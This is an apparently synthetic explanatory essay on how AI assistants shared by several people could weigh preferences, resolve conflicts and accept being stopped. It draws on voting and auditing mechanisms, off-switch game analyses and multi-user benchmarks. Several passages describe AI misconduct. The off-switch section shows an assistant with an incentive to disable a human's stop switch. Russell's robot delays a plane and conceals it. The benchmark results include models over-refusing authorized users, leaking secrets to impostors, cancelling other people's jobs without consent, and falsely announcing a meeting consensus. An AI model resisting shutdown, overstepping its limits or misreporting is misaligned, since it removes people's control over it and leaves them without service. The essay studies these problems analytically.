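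Votes saved until the last decision can do more damage in a larger group. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) gave each person one vote per decision plus bonus votes to use whenever they liked. Everyone casts all their remaining votes on the last decision, so the totals no longer show who cares most. Someone who has saved two bonus votes can then override two others who have used theirs. On a scale from 0 (random choices whenever people disagree) to 100 (the side with more at stake always wins), storable votes scored 38 points more than ordinary votes in groups of two and 4 more in groups of six. They scored 3 points less in groups of three, where ordinary majorities already work well.

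### Credits and quadratic voting

Credits let people express finer differences than "important" and "ordinary". In the auctions that *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) studies, each person starts with credits in proportion to a fixed share of the resource. In each round, the highest bidder gets the resource and pays their bid. The credits are worth nothing outside the auctions, so people value them only for winning later rounds.

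In quadratic voting, the number of credits a person pays is the square of the number of votes they cast on an issue, so one vote costs one credit and two cost four. Suppose Ruth has 100 credits for two yes-or-no decisions, and winning is worth 4 to her in the first and 3 in the second. If each vote is equally likely to change either result, she does best by voting in proportion to her stakes, with 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which cost 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If every vote cost one credit, she would put all 100 on the first decision.

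But if Omar's stakes are 40 and 30, he also casts 8 and 6 votes. Equal credits have the same effect here as variance normalization over all combinations of results, so they too give no extra influence to someone whose illness raises the stakes of every decision. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) points out that equal credits prevent differences in wealth from affecting votes, which is an advantage over paying with money.

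A designer could give Omar a larger budget, but would need evidence other than his own word. Engelmann and Grimm note that a person can get a better budget by claiming to care a lot about almost everything. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) allows a different budget for each person but fixes the budgets before people learn what each item is worth to them.

*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) warns that ordinary voters may also struggle with the arithmetic, but software could bid for them. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that divide each person's values by a fixed number, chosen so that the credits last until the end.

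They apply this to goods that several people can use at once, such as data from a shared telescope. A researcher who expects others to pay can then bid low and use the data for free. Their solution relies on denying access to people who don't pay enough, which is possible with telescope data but not with the temperature of a shared room. Even with this solution, if the others spend too fast, a person's best response may be to do the same, because nobody will be left to share the cost later.

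In a "karma" system, whoever uses the resource gives credits to those who gave way. Because people can earn credits back, the system suits a household that will share the resource indefinitely. *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) reports an experiment with participants recruited online, in which nearly everyone did better than under random allocation, even though their bids differed from the theoretical optimum.

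### Auditing some of the claims

All these budgets limit exaggeration without checking whether a particular claim is true. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study an assistant that can check claims but can't set quotas in advance, because it doesn't know how often each person has strong preferences.

In their model, K people share one item, such as a car, for T rounds. In each round, each person's value for the item is between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that person's own fixed distribution. Everyone reports a value, and the assistant gives the item to one person. The assistant can then pay for an audit that reveals the winner's true value. It can't take the item back, so it can only punish a lie by excluding the winner from future rounds.

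The simplest method gives the item to whoever reports the highest value, audits the winner with a fixed probability *p*, and permanently excludes anyone caught misreporting. A person who lies gains at most 1 now and risks losing everything they could expect later. With *p* = 0.1, no one whose future access is worth more than 10 can expect to benefit from lying. In every equilibrium with K people, the total loss compared with always choosing the person who values the item most is at most K(K − 1)/*p*, however long the game lasts. For two people and *p* = 0.1, that is 20. But the number of audits grows in proportion to the length of the game, T.

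Their main method, AdaAudit, audits less when people have more to lose. It assumes that at least one person always values the item at some known amount *c* or more. Each round goes as follows:

1. Everyone who is still in the game reports a value. The highest reporter gets the item, unless the report is below *c*, in which case nobody does.
2. The assistant audits the winner with probability

$$\min\left(\frac{4(1+K^2)}{(T-t)\,\hat q\,c},\; 1\right)$$

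where T − t is the number of rounds left and $\hat q$ is an estimate of how often this person wins. Until it has an estimate, it audits every win.

3. If the audit shows that the winner overstated the value, the assistant excludes that person for good and discards all its estimates.
4. If the winner stays in and has no estimate yet, the assistant uses the share of rounds that person has won since the last exclusion. It asks everyone whether this number is badly wrong. If anyone objects, it discards the number and keeps auditing that person's wins.

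People have reason to object when an estimate is wrong. If the estimate for Ruth is too high, she faces too few audits and could get away with lying, so Omar will object. If it is too low, she faces too many audits and will object herself.

Dai and colleagues prove that this method has an equilibrium in which total loss is at most K² and the number of audits grows only in proportion to K³ log(T)/*c*. Near the end, exclusion is a weak threat, so some people may lie even though they are certain to be audited. These lies do limited damage because the assistant can exclude each person only once.

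AdaAudit's advantage over fixed-probability audits is modest in a small, short game and much larger in a long one, which makes it more attractive for a computing cluster than for a family car. Suppose two people each win half the time, *c* is 0.5 and there are 1,000 rounds. The audit probability rises from 8% at the start to 100% in the last 80 rounds. This takes about 280 audits in total, plus any extra ones needed for the estimates, and the loss is at most 4. The same number of audits at a fixed probability would guarantee a loss of at most about 7. Over a million rounds, AdaAudit would need about 830 audits to keep the limit at 4, while the same number at a fixed probability would guarantee only a limit of about 2,400.

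Random audit errors matter more than errors that people cause. If everyone can inflate their audited value by the same amount, everyone will inflate their reports to match, and the person with the highest value will usually still win. Random errors can make an honest person lose access permanently, and they weaken the guarantee more as the error rate and the number of rounds grow.

### Households that change, and people who team up

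An AI assistant can easily keep a record of claims and credits, but audits are harder. If Ruth says she needs the car for a hospital appointment, the assistant may be able to check her calendar, but the calendar won't show that the trip is worth 0.8 to her and Omar's is worth 0.6 to him. The audits in Dai and colleagues' model reveal these numbers, on a scale already comparable between people. A real assistant could more plausibly punish false statements of fact, but people could still exaggerate how much true facts matter to them.

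People who are about to leave have little reason to save credits or fear exclusion. If Ruth moves out next week, she will spend all her credits now. Someone who can return under a new account can also escape a punishment or collect a second budget. Permanent exclusion would be far too harsh in a family, and temporary exclusion deters less.

A budget can also become outdated when someone's needs change. A new baby can make a quiet evening important to Ruth almost every night, while her budget is still based on last year's needs. If the assistant raises her budget whenever she uses it up quickly, she has a reason to do so. The assistant could revise budgets at fixed dates and rely on evidence other than past claims, but it would then respond slowly when someone's life changed suddenly.

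Several people can also coordinate their claims. Suppose Vera moves in and, like Omar, wants friends over every evening. If they each use their three claims independently, at least one of them makes a claim on an average of 5.1 evenings in ten. By agreeing never to claim the same evening, they can raise this to 6.

Jackson and Sonnenschein deal with this by checking combinations of reports. Two independent people with these quotas would both make a claim on about 9% of evenings. If a group's pattern differs too much from what independent reports would produce, the assistant replaces its reports with random ones. They prove that the gain from collusion vanishes as the number of decisions grows. But over ten evenings, two honest people have a 29% chance of never claiming the same evening, so the check needs a much longer record. It also assumes that people's preferences are independent. If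 Omar and Vera both care most about evenings when their team is playing, their honest claims will coincide too often, and the assistant will treat them as colluders.

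## Who may stop the assistant, and whose preferences count

In an assistance game with one human, an assistant that is unsure what she wants has a reason to let her switch it off. This safety argument can fail with two humans, because an assistant that maximizes their total utility can have a reason to disable the switch.

### The off-switch argument

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an assistant that is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. The assistant can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to stop it or let it go ahead.

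Suppose the assistant thinks the action's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 3. Acting at once is worth 1 on average. If the assistant waits, she stops the action in the 25% of cases where it would harm her. In the other 75%, the action is worth 1.5 on average, so waiting is worth 1.125 overall. Waiting is never worse than acting, because she stops only harmful actions, and it is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks that both harm and benefit are possible.

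The argument needs a human who judges well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. If the human follows the noisy choice formula used earlier, and the assistant's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the assistant waits only if

$$|\mu| \le \frac{k\sigma^2}{2}$$

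where *k* again measures how consistently she chooses. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derived this threshold. If the assistant expects a gain of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, it waits only for someone whose *k* is at least 2.

### Two people and one switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human to future work, and later versions of the game have mostly changed other things, such as what each party can observe. Agrawal and colleagues add more assistants but keep one human. They show that two assistants that would each wait for approval when acting alone may refuse to wait when both are active, unless the effects of their actions add up.

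Suppose instead that the action affects two people, Ruth and Omar. Their gains are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 3. Each person presses stop if the action would harm them personally, and the assistant maximizes the sum of their gains.

When only Ruth presses, she would lose 0.5 on average if the assistant continued, and Omar would gain 1.5. The expected total is still +1, so the assistant has no reason of its own to stop.

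| When the action is stopped | Average total |
|---|---|
| Never | 2.00 |
| If either person presses | 1.69 |
| Only if both press | 2.06 |
| Whenever the true total is negative | 2.08 |

If either person can veto the action, it goes ahead only when both gain, which happens 9 times in 16. This lowers the average total by 0.31, so the assistant has an incentive to disable a switch that either person can use alone. It does better keeping a switch that works only when both people press it.

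Ruth's press reliably reflects her own interests, but it is a poor sign of the total. When exactly one person presses, the total is negative only one time in six. For an assistant that maximizes the total, her self-interest therefore has much the same effect as the toddler's confusion.

The assistant would stop after a single press if it had been more pessimistic to begin with. If each person's gain ranged from −3 to 1, for example, one press would leave an expected total of −1. But the assistant would have expected the action to do harm even before the press. With evenly spread gains like these, one person's press and the other's silence leave the assistant doing what it would have done without asking. This is a serious weakness, because people most need a switch when the assistant wrongly believes that its action is good.

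A single press would also matter if it might signal a disaster. In the original example, the assistant would stop if it thought more than about 1 in 100 presses meant a loss of 100. But it would need to have considered that possibility in advance.

Other objectives lead to different results. An assistant that maximizes the lowest gain stops whenever anyone presses, since switching off leaves everyone at 0. Each person can therefore veto everything, which greatly reduces the total gain in a larger group. Among ten people with gains like Ruth's and Omar's, nobody presses only about 6% of the time. The average total under this rule is less than 1, compared with 10 if the assistant never asks.

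### Stopping as a rule

If the assistant maximizes the total and a designer wants Ruth to be able to stop it on her own, the designer has to make this a rule. Installing a button is not enough. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that an AI system, unlike ordinary machinery, can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. Here the assistant would also have a motive to do so, since Ruth's veto lowers the total.

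One solution is to rank obeying the off switch above doing the task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives the assistant five separate goals in strict order of priority, including deferring to the human and keeping the switch accessible. Task reward is another of the five, and no amount of it can outweigh deference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) similarly treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the task.

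The designer still has to decide whose request counts. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an assistant, in specified circumstances, to shut down on request and not to try to prevent such requests. With several humans, the designer could let anyone stop an action that mainly affects them, but require requests from two people to stop the heating for the whole flat.

For a single action, all of these rules are strategyproof, as is a majority vote between two settings. But over many actions, a veto gives people bargaining power. Ruth could block things Omar wants until he gives way on the thermostat.

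A milder rule would let anyone pause the assistant while it finds out more. If a pause lowered the total by 0.1 but revealed the true gains, the average total would be 2.04, slightly more than if the assistant never asked. The assistant would then have its own reason to allow pauses. But if it has to rely on what Ruth and Omar tell it during the pause, they can exaggerate.

### Who is a principal

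The people who may stop an assistant need not be the people it serves. A self-driving car should give full weight to a toddler's interests, but it shouldn't obey the toddler. A pedestrian should be able to stop a delivery robot that is about to hit them, but not to send it on errands. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between an assistant that accepts correction from legitimate principals and one that follows anyone's instructions, and argues that deciding whose interests take precedence is a question of governance as well as a technical one.

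Critch and Russell describe principals as the people, companies or states that cooperate to build or obtain the assistant. This definition suits a contract, but it leaves out children, guests and neighbors. Including them can change the decision as much as changing the weights does. In the original thermostat example, if Omar has two children who share his preferences and also count as principals, the effect is the same as tripling his utilities, and C wins instead of B. The principals can't settle who counts by voting, because they would first have to agree on who may vote.

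### Loyal and impartial assistants

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) compares an assistant that is loyal to its owner with one that serves everyone equally. He imagines a robot, Robbie, whose owner, Harriet, has booked her anniversary dinner and a meeting with an official for the same evening. Robbie delays the official's plane so that she can go to the dinner. A loyal Robbie would never delay the plane if Harriet cares about other people, but nothing in his objective prevents it if she doesn't.

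Russell argues that making Harriet legally liable for what Robbie does would not solve the problem, because Robbie would make sure that nobody could detect what he did. Robbie could also behave badly without breaking the law, for example by pushing into queues or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt.

An impartial Robbie has the opposite problem. When Harriet comes home hungry, he tells her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it wouldn't help anyone. Russell suggests giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Society could compensate her when it needs him elsewhere, and robots could coordinate so they don't all leave at once.

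In a review titled *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal for her. This is a good objection. Suppose $100 is worth the same to Harriet and to a stranger. Robbie will leave the stranger's money alone only if the stranger's weight is at least as high as Harriet's. But with equal weights, he leaves Harriet to help needier people in Somalia. So no single weight on strangers will make Robbie both stay to cook Harriet's dinner and refrain from stealing for her.

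To get both, Robbie has to treat harming strangers differently from failing to help them, as a reader suggested in the comments on Hanson's review. One way is to give strangers a floor, like the welfare floors described earlier, so that Robbie may not leave them worse off than if he had done nothing. He could then cook for Harriet but not rob anyone. He would still walk past the person having a heart attack. If he gave strangers enough weight to make him stop and help, he might also leave for Somalia.

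Hanson thinks Russell exaggerates the danger of loyal robots. He argues that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and work together to discourage it, so the problem will be no worse than with clever human servants. His argument is plausible for theft between people with equally capable robots. But this monitoring offers less protection to people who have no robot, and it doesn't make anyone help the person with the heart attack.

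Some tasks require loyalty. If an assistant is selling Harriet's used car, a higher price helps her exactly as much as it hurts the buyer, so an impartial assistant that counts only dollars has no reason to bargain. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 language models on tasks of this kind, in which the model must keep its principal's secrets and resist pressure from the other party. Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of test runs, but three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal. Loyalty has limits even in these tasks, since the tests also penalize a model for revealing confidential information about third parties.

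### Kindness counted twice

Outsiders also influence the assistant through principals who care about them. Principals who care about each other have the same effect, which can lead an assistant that adds up utilities to treat kind people badly.

Russell writes a person's utility as their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other person's well-being. If Ruth's and Omar's well-being are $w_R$ and $w_O$, and their caring factors are $c_R$ and $c_O$, then

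$$U_R = w_R + c_R w_O \qquad U_O = w_O + c_O w_R$$

and the total is

$$U_R + U_O = (1 + c_O)\,w_R + (1 + c_R)\,w_O$$

The assistant therefore counts Omar's well-being once for his own sake and again because Ruth cares about him. Suppose their well-being at A, B and C is (0.9, 0.1, 0) for Ruth and (0, 0.1, 0.9) for Omar. If neither cares about the other, A and C tie with a total of 0.9. If Ruth's caring factor is 0.5 and Omar's is 0, the total for C rises to 1.35, so the assistant chooses Ruth's least comfortable setting because she cares about Omar and he doesn't care about her.

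Russell replies that the kind person would be at peace with such an outcome and would even resist a transfer in their own favor. His formula doesn't support this in general. Ruth's utility is 0.45 at C and 0.9 at A, so she would welcome a switch to A. She would resist it only if her caring factor were above 1, which would mean that Omar's well-being mattered more to her than her own, as in Russell's example of a parent with a newborn.

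The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore people's altruistic or malicious concern for others' welfare, except where that concern affects their own welfare. If Ruth feels happier when Omar is comfortable, that happiness still counts. This removes the double counting, but it can produce a decision nobody wants. Suppose Omar is Ruth's son, and she cares three times as much about his comfort as about her own. Both of them would then prefer C in the original thermostat example, but an assistant that counts only each person's own comfort would still choose B.

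If both caring factors are 1, Ruth and Omar each want to maximize the sum of their well-being. If each also knows how an action affects the other, both press stop exactly when that sum is negative, and the off-switch argument works as it did with one human. But few people who share an assistant care that much about each other.

### Envy and malice

A caring factor can also be negative. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" experiments as evidence that some people will make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. Russell thinks envy and pride are more common causes than sadism. He reports a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a Bangladeshi farmer who had lost his house and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was quite happy, because his neighbor had lost his wife and all his children.

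In Russell's formula, envy and pride both depend on the gap between the two people. If Ruth's envy is *e* and her pride is *p*, her utility becomes

$$U_R = (1 + e + p)\,w_R + (c_R - e - p)\,w_O$$

Adding up utilities would reward Ruth for these feelings. If her envy is 0.5, her pride and caring factor are both 0, and Omar cares only about himself, the total is $1.5w_R + 0.5w_O$. With the original thermostat numbers as well-being, A scores 0.9, B scores 0.8 and C scores 0.3, so Ruth's envy moves the thermostat from B to A, her favorite setting.

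In his 1977 work on preference utilitarianism, Harsanyi proposed leaving out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that goodwill toward one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. Russell mostly agrees and thinks designers may cautiously favor the victims.

Excluding malicious preferences means giving up part of the case for adding utilities. Suppose Ruth and Omar are in a feud, and each cares twice as much about hurting the other as about their own well-being. A policy that lowers each one's well-being by 1 is worth −1 + 2 = 1 to each, so both prefer it to peace. Strong Pareto, the condition that keeps the weights in Harsanyi's theorem positive, then requires the assistant to choose the policy. An assistant that ignores malice will rightly refuse, but strong Pareto can then apply only to the preferences that remain.

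Someone also has to decide which preferences to exclude. In *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, Heath (1988) criticizes Harsanyi's related proposal to disregard choices that people make rashly or in strong excitement, calling the resulting theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The worry about freedom also applies to excluding resentment. If Omar has taken more than his share for months, Ruth's resentment may be a fair complaint, and an assistant that excludes it will side with him.

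The assistant may not be able to identify envy from people's behavior. If Ruth has a caring factor of 0.5 and an envy of 0.4, her utility is $1.4w_R + 0.1w_O$, so she makes the same choices as someone with no envy and a caring factor of about 0.07. After removing envy, the assistant should treat Ruth as much more caring than the other person, but it can't tell them apart by their choices. Russell adds that pride may be connected to self-respect, so removing it could take away something people need.

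In the later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell still lists malicious preferences and the desire for status among the open problems. A household assistant can manage part of the problem. When Omar is away, Ruth's choice of temperature affects only her, so it reflects what she wants for herself rather than kindness or envy toward him. The assistant can use such choices to estimate each person's own comfort, and give little weight to what people want for each other unless they agree to it.

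## Language-model assistants with several users

OpenAI's assistants are meant to follow a ranking of authority, not to estimate how much each principal cares and add up the results. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Below them are OpenAI's system-level instructions, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's, and finally guidelines that a model can drop when the context calls for it. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, even if the lower-ranked person has far more at stake.

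In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking, or chain of command, "fundamentally unchanged". One value is care, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes attending to the circumstances of everyone the model's work affects. But OpenAI explained in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue autonomously, so it doesn't want them to choose a social welfare function for themselves.

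Ranking people is strategyproof, like the earlier rule that lets Omar choose only among Ruth's favorites, whereas weighing their preferences is not. However, Omar can still gain by pretending to be Ruth.

The ranking also doesn't settle a dispute between Ruth and Omar when both are users. Under the 2025 document, the model should follow the later of two conflicting messages at the same level. This makes sense when one person changes her mind, but applied literally to two people, it lets whoever wrote last set the thermostat. A developer, who outranks users, can prevent this by telling the model to take a vote or use the median. The developer then chooses the social welfare function and has to label who wrote each message, because the message format in the 2025 document includes the sender's role but has no field for a name.

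Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue. Good character alone wouldn't settle the dispute between Ruth and Omar either, because a considerate person setting their thermostat would still have to decide how to compare their comfort.

### Following a stated ranking

Muses-Bench, the test by Yang and colleagues that includes the chief executive and the engineer, measures how well models apply such rules. Its general formula is a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with limits on what the assistant may do, but the researchers fix the weights and utilities in advance for each task. They stress that they are testing compliance with explicit policies, and they leave the weighing of preferences to future work.

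They tested 26 models on three tasks: handling conflicting instructions, controlling access to confidential information, and scheduling meetings. These are the scores, out of 100, for four of the strongest models.

| | Choosing which requests to follow | Carrying them out | Keeping secrets | Serving authorized people | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
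| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The first column comes from 304 scenarios in which 2 to 10 people make requests and the model lists the requests it will follow. The model loses points for accepting a request it should refuse and for refusing one it should accept. The second column comes from 1,298 scenarios in which the model writes the replies and a program checks whether they meet simple requirements such as word limits.

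Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the conflicts, but their control experiment supports this for only some models. They reran the scenarios with only one person's request, so the model had nothing to arbitrate. Where requests had conflicted, they used a highest-ranked person's. If conflict caused the drop, the gap between the scenarios that originally had conflicts and those that didn't should have disappeared.

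| | Points lost in conflict scenarios, everyone present | Points lost, one person's request alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.8 | −4.3 (a gain) |

For the first two models, most or all of the gap remained, so the requests in the conflict scenarios were probably harder for them to carry out even without the conflict. For GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, the competing requests seem to explain most of the loss.

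A model's own assumptions about who should be in charge can also affect its performance. In one variant, the researchers gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the model that authority depended on who owned the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, while the other three models in the control experiment scored about the same as before. A household assistant with similar assumptions could side with a parent over an adult child, even after being told that the child owns the flat.

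Spelling out the policy more fully doesn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B's score rose 7.3 points but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell 5.8. They caution that they rank people by seniority only for the test. In real use, they want authority to come from things like ownership and consent, and for people to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

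### Secrets and impostors

In the second task, the assistant guards a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it. Others try to get access by falsely claiming authorization, applying pressure or playing a role. Users have a reason to lie in this way when an assistant ranks them by authority.

A model can keep every secret by refusing everyone, so Yang and colleagues also measure how often authorized people get what they ask for. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it properly served only about 60% of authorized people. Privacy scores also tended to fall as conversations went on, with Claude Sonnet 5's dropping from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, Claude 3.5 Haiku kept refusing to open a vault but disclosed a valuable session ID after the other person invented a pretext.

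When the researchers removed everyone except the attacker, the effect on this erosion depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell by 6.6 points over a conversation with a lone attacker and by 20.2 points when other people were present. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations with a lone attacker and never when others were present.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users keeps models like GPT-5.2 attentive to the policy. General caution seems at least as likely an explanation, because GPT-5.2 also served fewer authorized people when others were present (60.3%, compared with 99.5% when they were alone). In either case, developers shouldn't rely on the model to recognize an impostor. Yang and colleagues recommend access checks outside the model, which a persuasive message can't change.

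### Finding a time that suits everyone

Scheduling was the hardest task. The assistant has to find a meeting time for a group, and in half of the 216 scenarios some people state their constraints only when asked. GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate at 80.1%, with 85.2% when everyone stated their availability at the start and 75.0% when it had to ask. Larger groups made the task harder. Some failures were blatant. For example, Llama-3-70B proposed Wednesday at 10:30, a participant replied that this was impossible for him, and the model announced a consensus and booked that time.

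Most of the difficulty came from keeping track of people rather than from the calendars. When Yang and colleagues kept all the constraints the same but let a single organizer speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for each of the four models they tried. With all availability stated at the start, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4%.

A language model played the users, so the success rates don't predict how the assistants would do with real people. When a weaker model played the users, the success rates fell by 3 to 28 points.

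### One assistant for everyone, or one each

Ruth and Omar could each have their own assistant instead of sharing one. Each assistant would then serve one principal, as in Li and Shi's loyalty tests, and the two assistants would have to coordinate with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves everyone, called the coordinator, with a separate agent for each person, using 77 scenarios across four simulated environments. It tests the separate agents both with and without the ability to message one another.

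In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four people want 288 million tokens (the units in which language models process text) but share only 100 million. The agents don't see the value that the experimenters assigned to each job and have to infer it from the deadlines and consequences that people describe. The score is the value of the completed work as a share of the highest achievable value.

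| | Coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 never canceled or shrank another person's job without consent, so a clash of selfish agents doesn't explain the problem in its case. Part of the problem was inaction. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents interfered with other people's jobs about four to seven times per run, and runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Canceling a less important job raises the total, but the person who submitted it may reasonably object to not being asked.

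The second environment is a fully booked clinic. To fit in an urgent patient by the deadline, an agent has to move another patient's routine appointment and rebook that patient. An urgent case counts as a success only if both patients end up with an appointment and the urgent patient's is by the deadline. The table gives success rates when each patient explains everything in one call and when the facts arrive over several calls.

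| | One call: coordinator | One call: separate agents | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

The separate agents in this table could message one another, but this didn't always help. In the runs that allow a comparison, Claude Opus 5's agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them, though even the agents without messages could read shared patient notes. Missing information was not the main reason for Opus 5's failures. When the facts had come in over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant information in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's team missed. The agents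 often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

In the third environment, four programmers want their fixes merged before a software release, and there isn't time for all of them. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value, compared with 92% for the coordinator. In the fourth, a group orders food or books a trip, and one person makes a request, such as paying more than an equal share so that others pay less. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request was nearly always sent to the agent that completed the purchase, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent paid before the message arrived.

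### Fixes that put teams ahead

Much of this can be fixed. Paliskara and colleagues gave the teams sharing a computing budget an extra agent, with no jobs of its own, to direct the others toward the most valuable work. When they also told this agent to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, though the largest teams did not. In the software environment, teams reached 97% when every agent was told the release manager's priorities and a lead announced which fix to drop.

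In the clinic scenarios, extra instructions were enough to improve the teams' scores. The researchers told each agent not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information that came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Claude Opus 5's team rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 65.3% to 91.8%. Their coordinators had scored 84.3% and 74.2%, but without the extra instructions, so these results don't show that separate agents work better than a coordinator when both have good instructions.

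For group purchases, having a lead made almost no difference. Blocking payment until the paying agent had read its messages helped more. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed purchases with this block, Claude Opus 5's agents honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when rerun without it.

These fixes work partly by making each agent serve the group. If Ruth's agent drops her job because a lead ranks Omar's higher, it no longer acts only for her. A company can arrange this easily because a manager can set the priorities. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when people's agents just happen to use the same resource, there may be nobody to appoint a lead.

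### Users who exaggerate

The attackers in Muses-Bench lie about who they are, but neither study tests people who misstate what they want. Suppose Ruth and Omar need to meet. Both are free on Monday and Tuesday, but Ruth prefers Monday and Omar prefers Tuesday. The preferred day is worth 1 to each, the other day 0.5, and no meeting 0. If both are honest and the assistant tosses a coin, each gets 0.75 on average. If only Ruth lies and claims to be free only on Monday, she gets 1 and Omar gets 0.5. If Omar also lies and claims to be free only on Tuesday, there is no meeting. Muses-Bench would count the Monday meeting that Ruth got by lying as a complete success for the assistant, because it checks the chosen time against the availability that people state.

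The shared computing budget gives people an even stronger reason to exaggerate, since there isn't enough for everyone and the agents judge each job's importance by what its owner writes. A coordinator that is good at spotting urgent work is also easy to exploit, because it responds strongly to claims of urgency. Its advantage over separate agents might therefore shrink with real users. Limiting the number of urgent jobs per person might help, as the limit on claims did in Engelmann and Grimm's experiment. Researchers could test this by giving simulated users true values that differ from what they say, and scoring the assistant on the true values.

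The studies also don't test whether an assistant can work out how much weight to give each person. In the computing environment, an agent has to infer that one job matters more than another, but the experimenters have already put everyone's jobs on one scale of value. An assistant for real colleagues would have to decide how one person's missed deadline compares with another's.

That is difficult to score, because there may be no correct answer. Researchers could still test for weights that are clearly wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that, without an explicit rule, models may favor people who write assertively or whose role comes up often. To test for this, researchers could give Ruth and Omar the same stakes, swap their writing styles, and check whether the thermostat setting changes.
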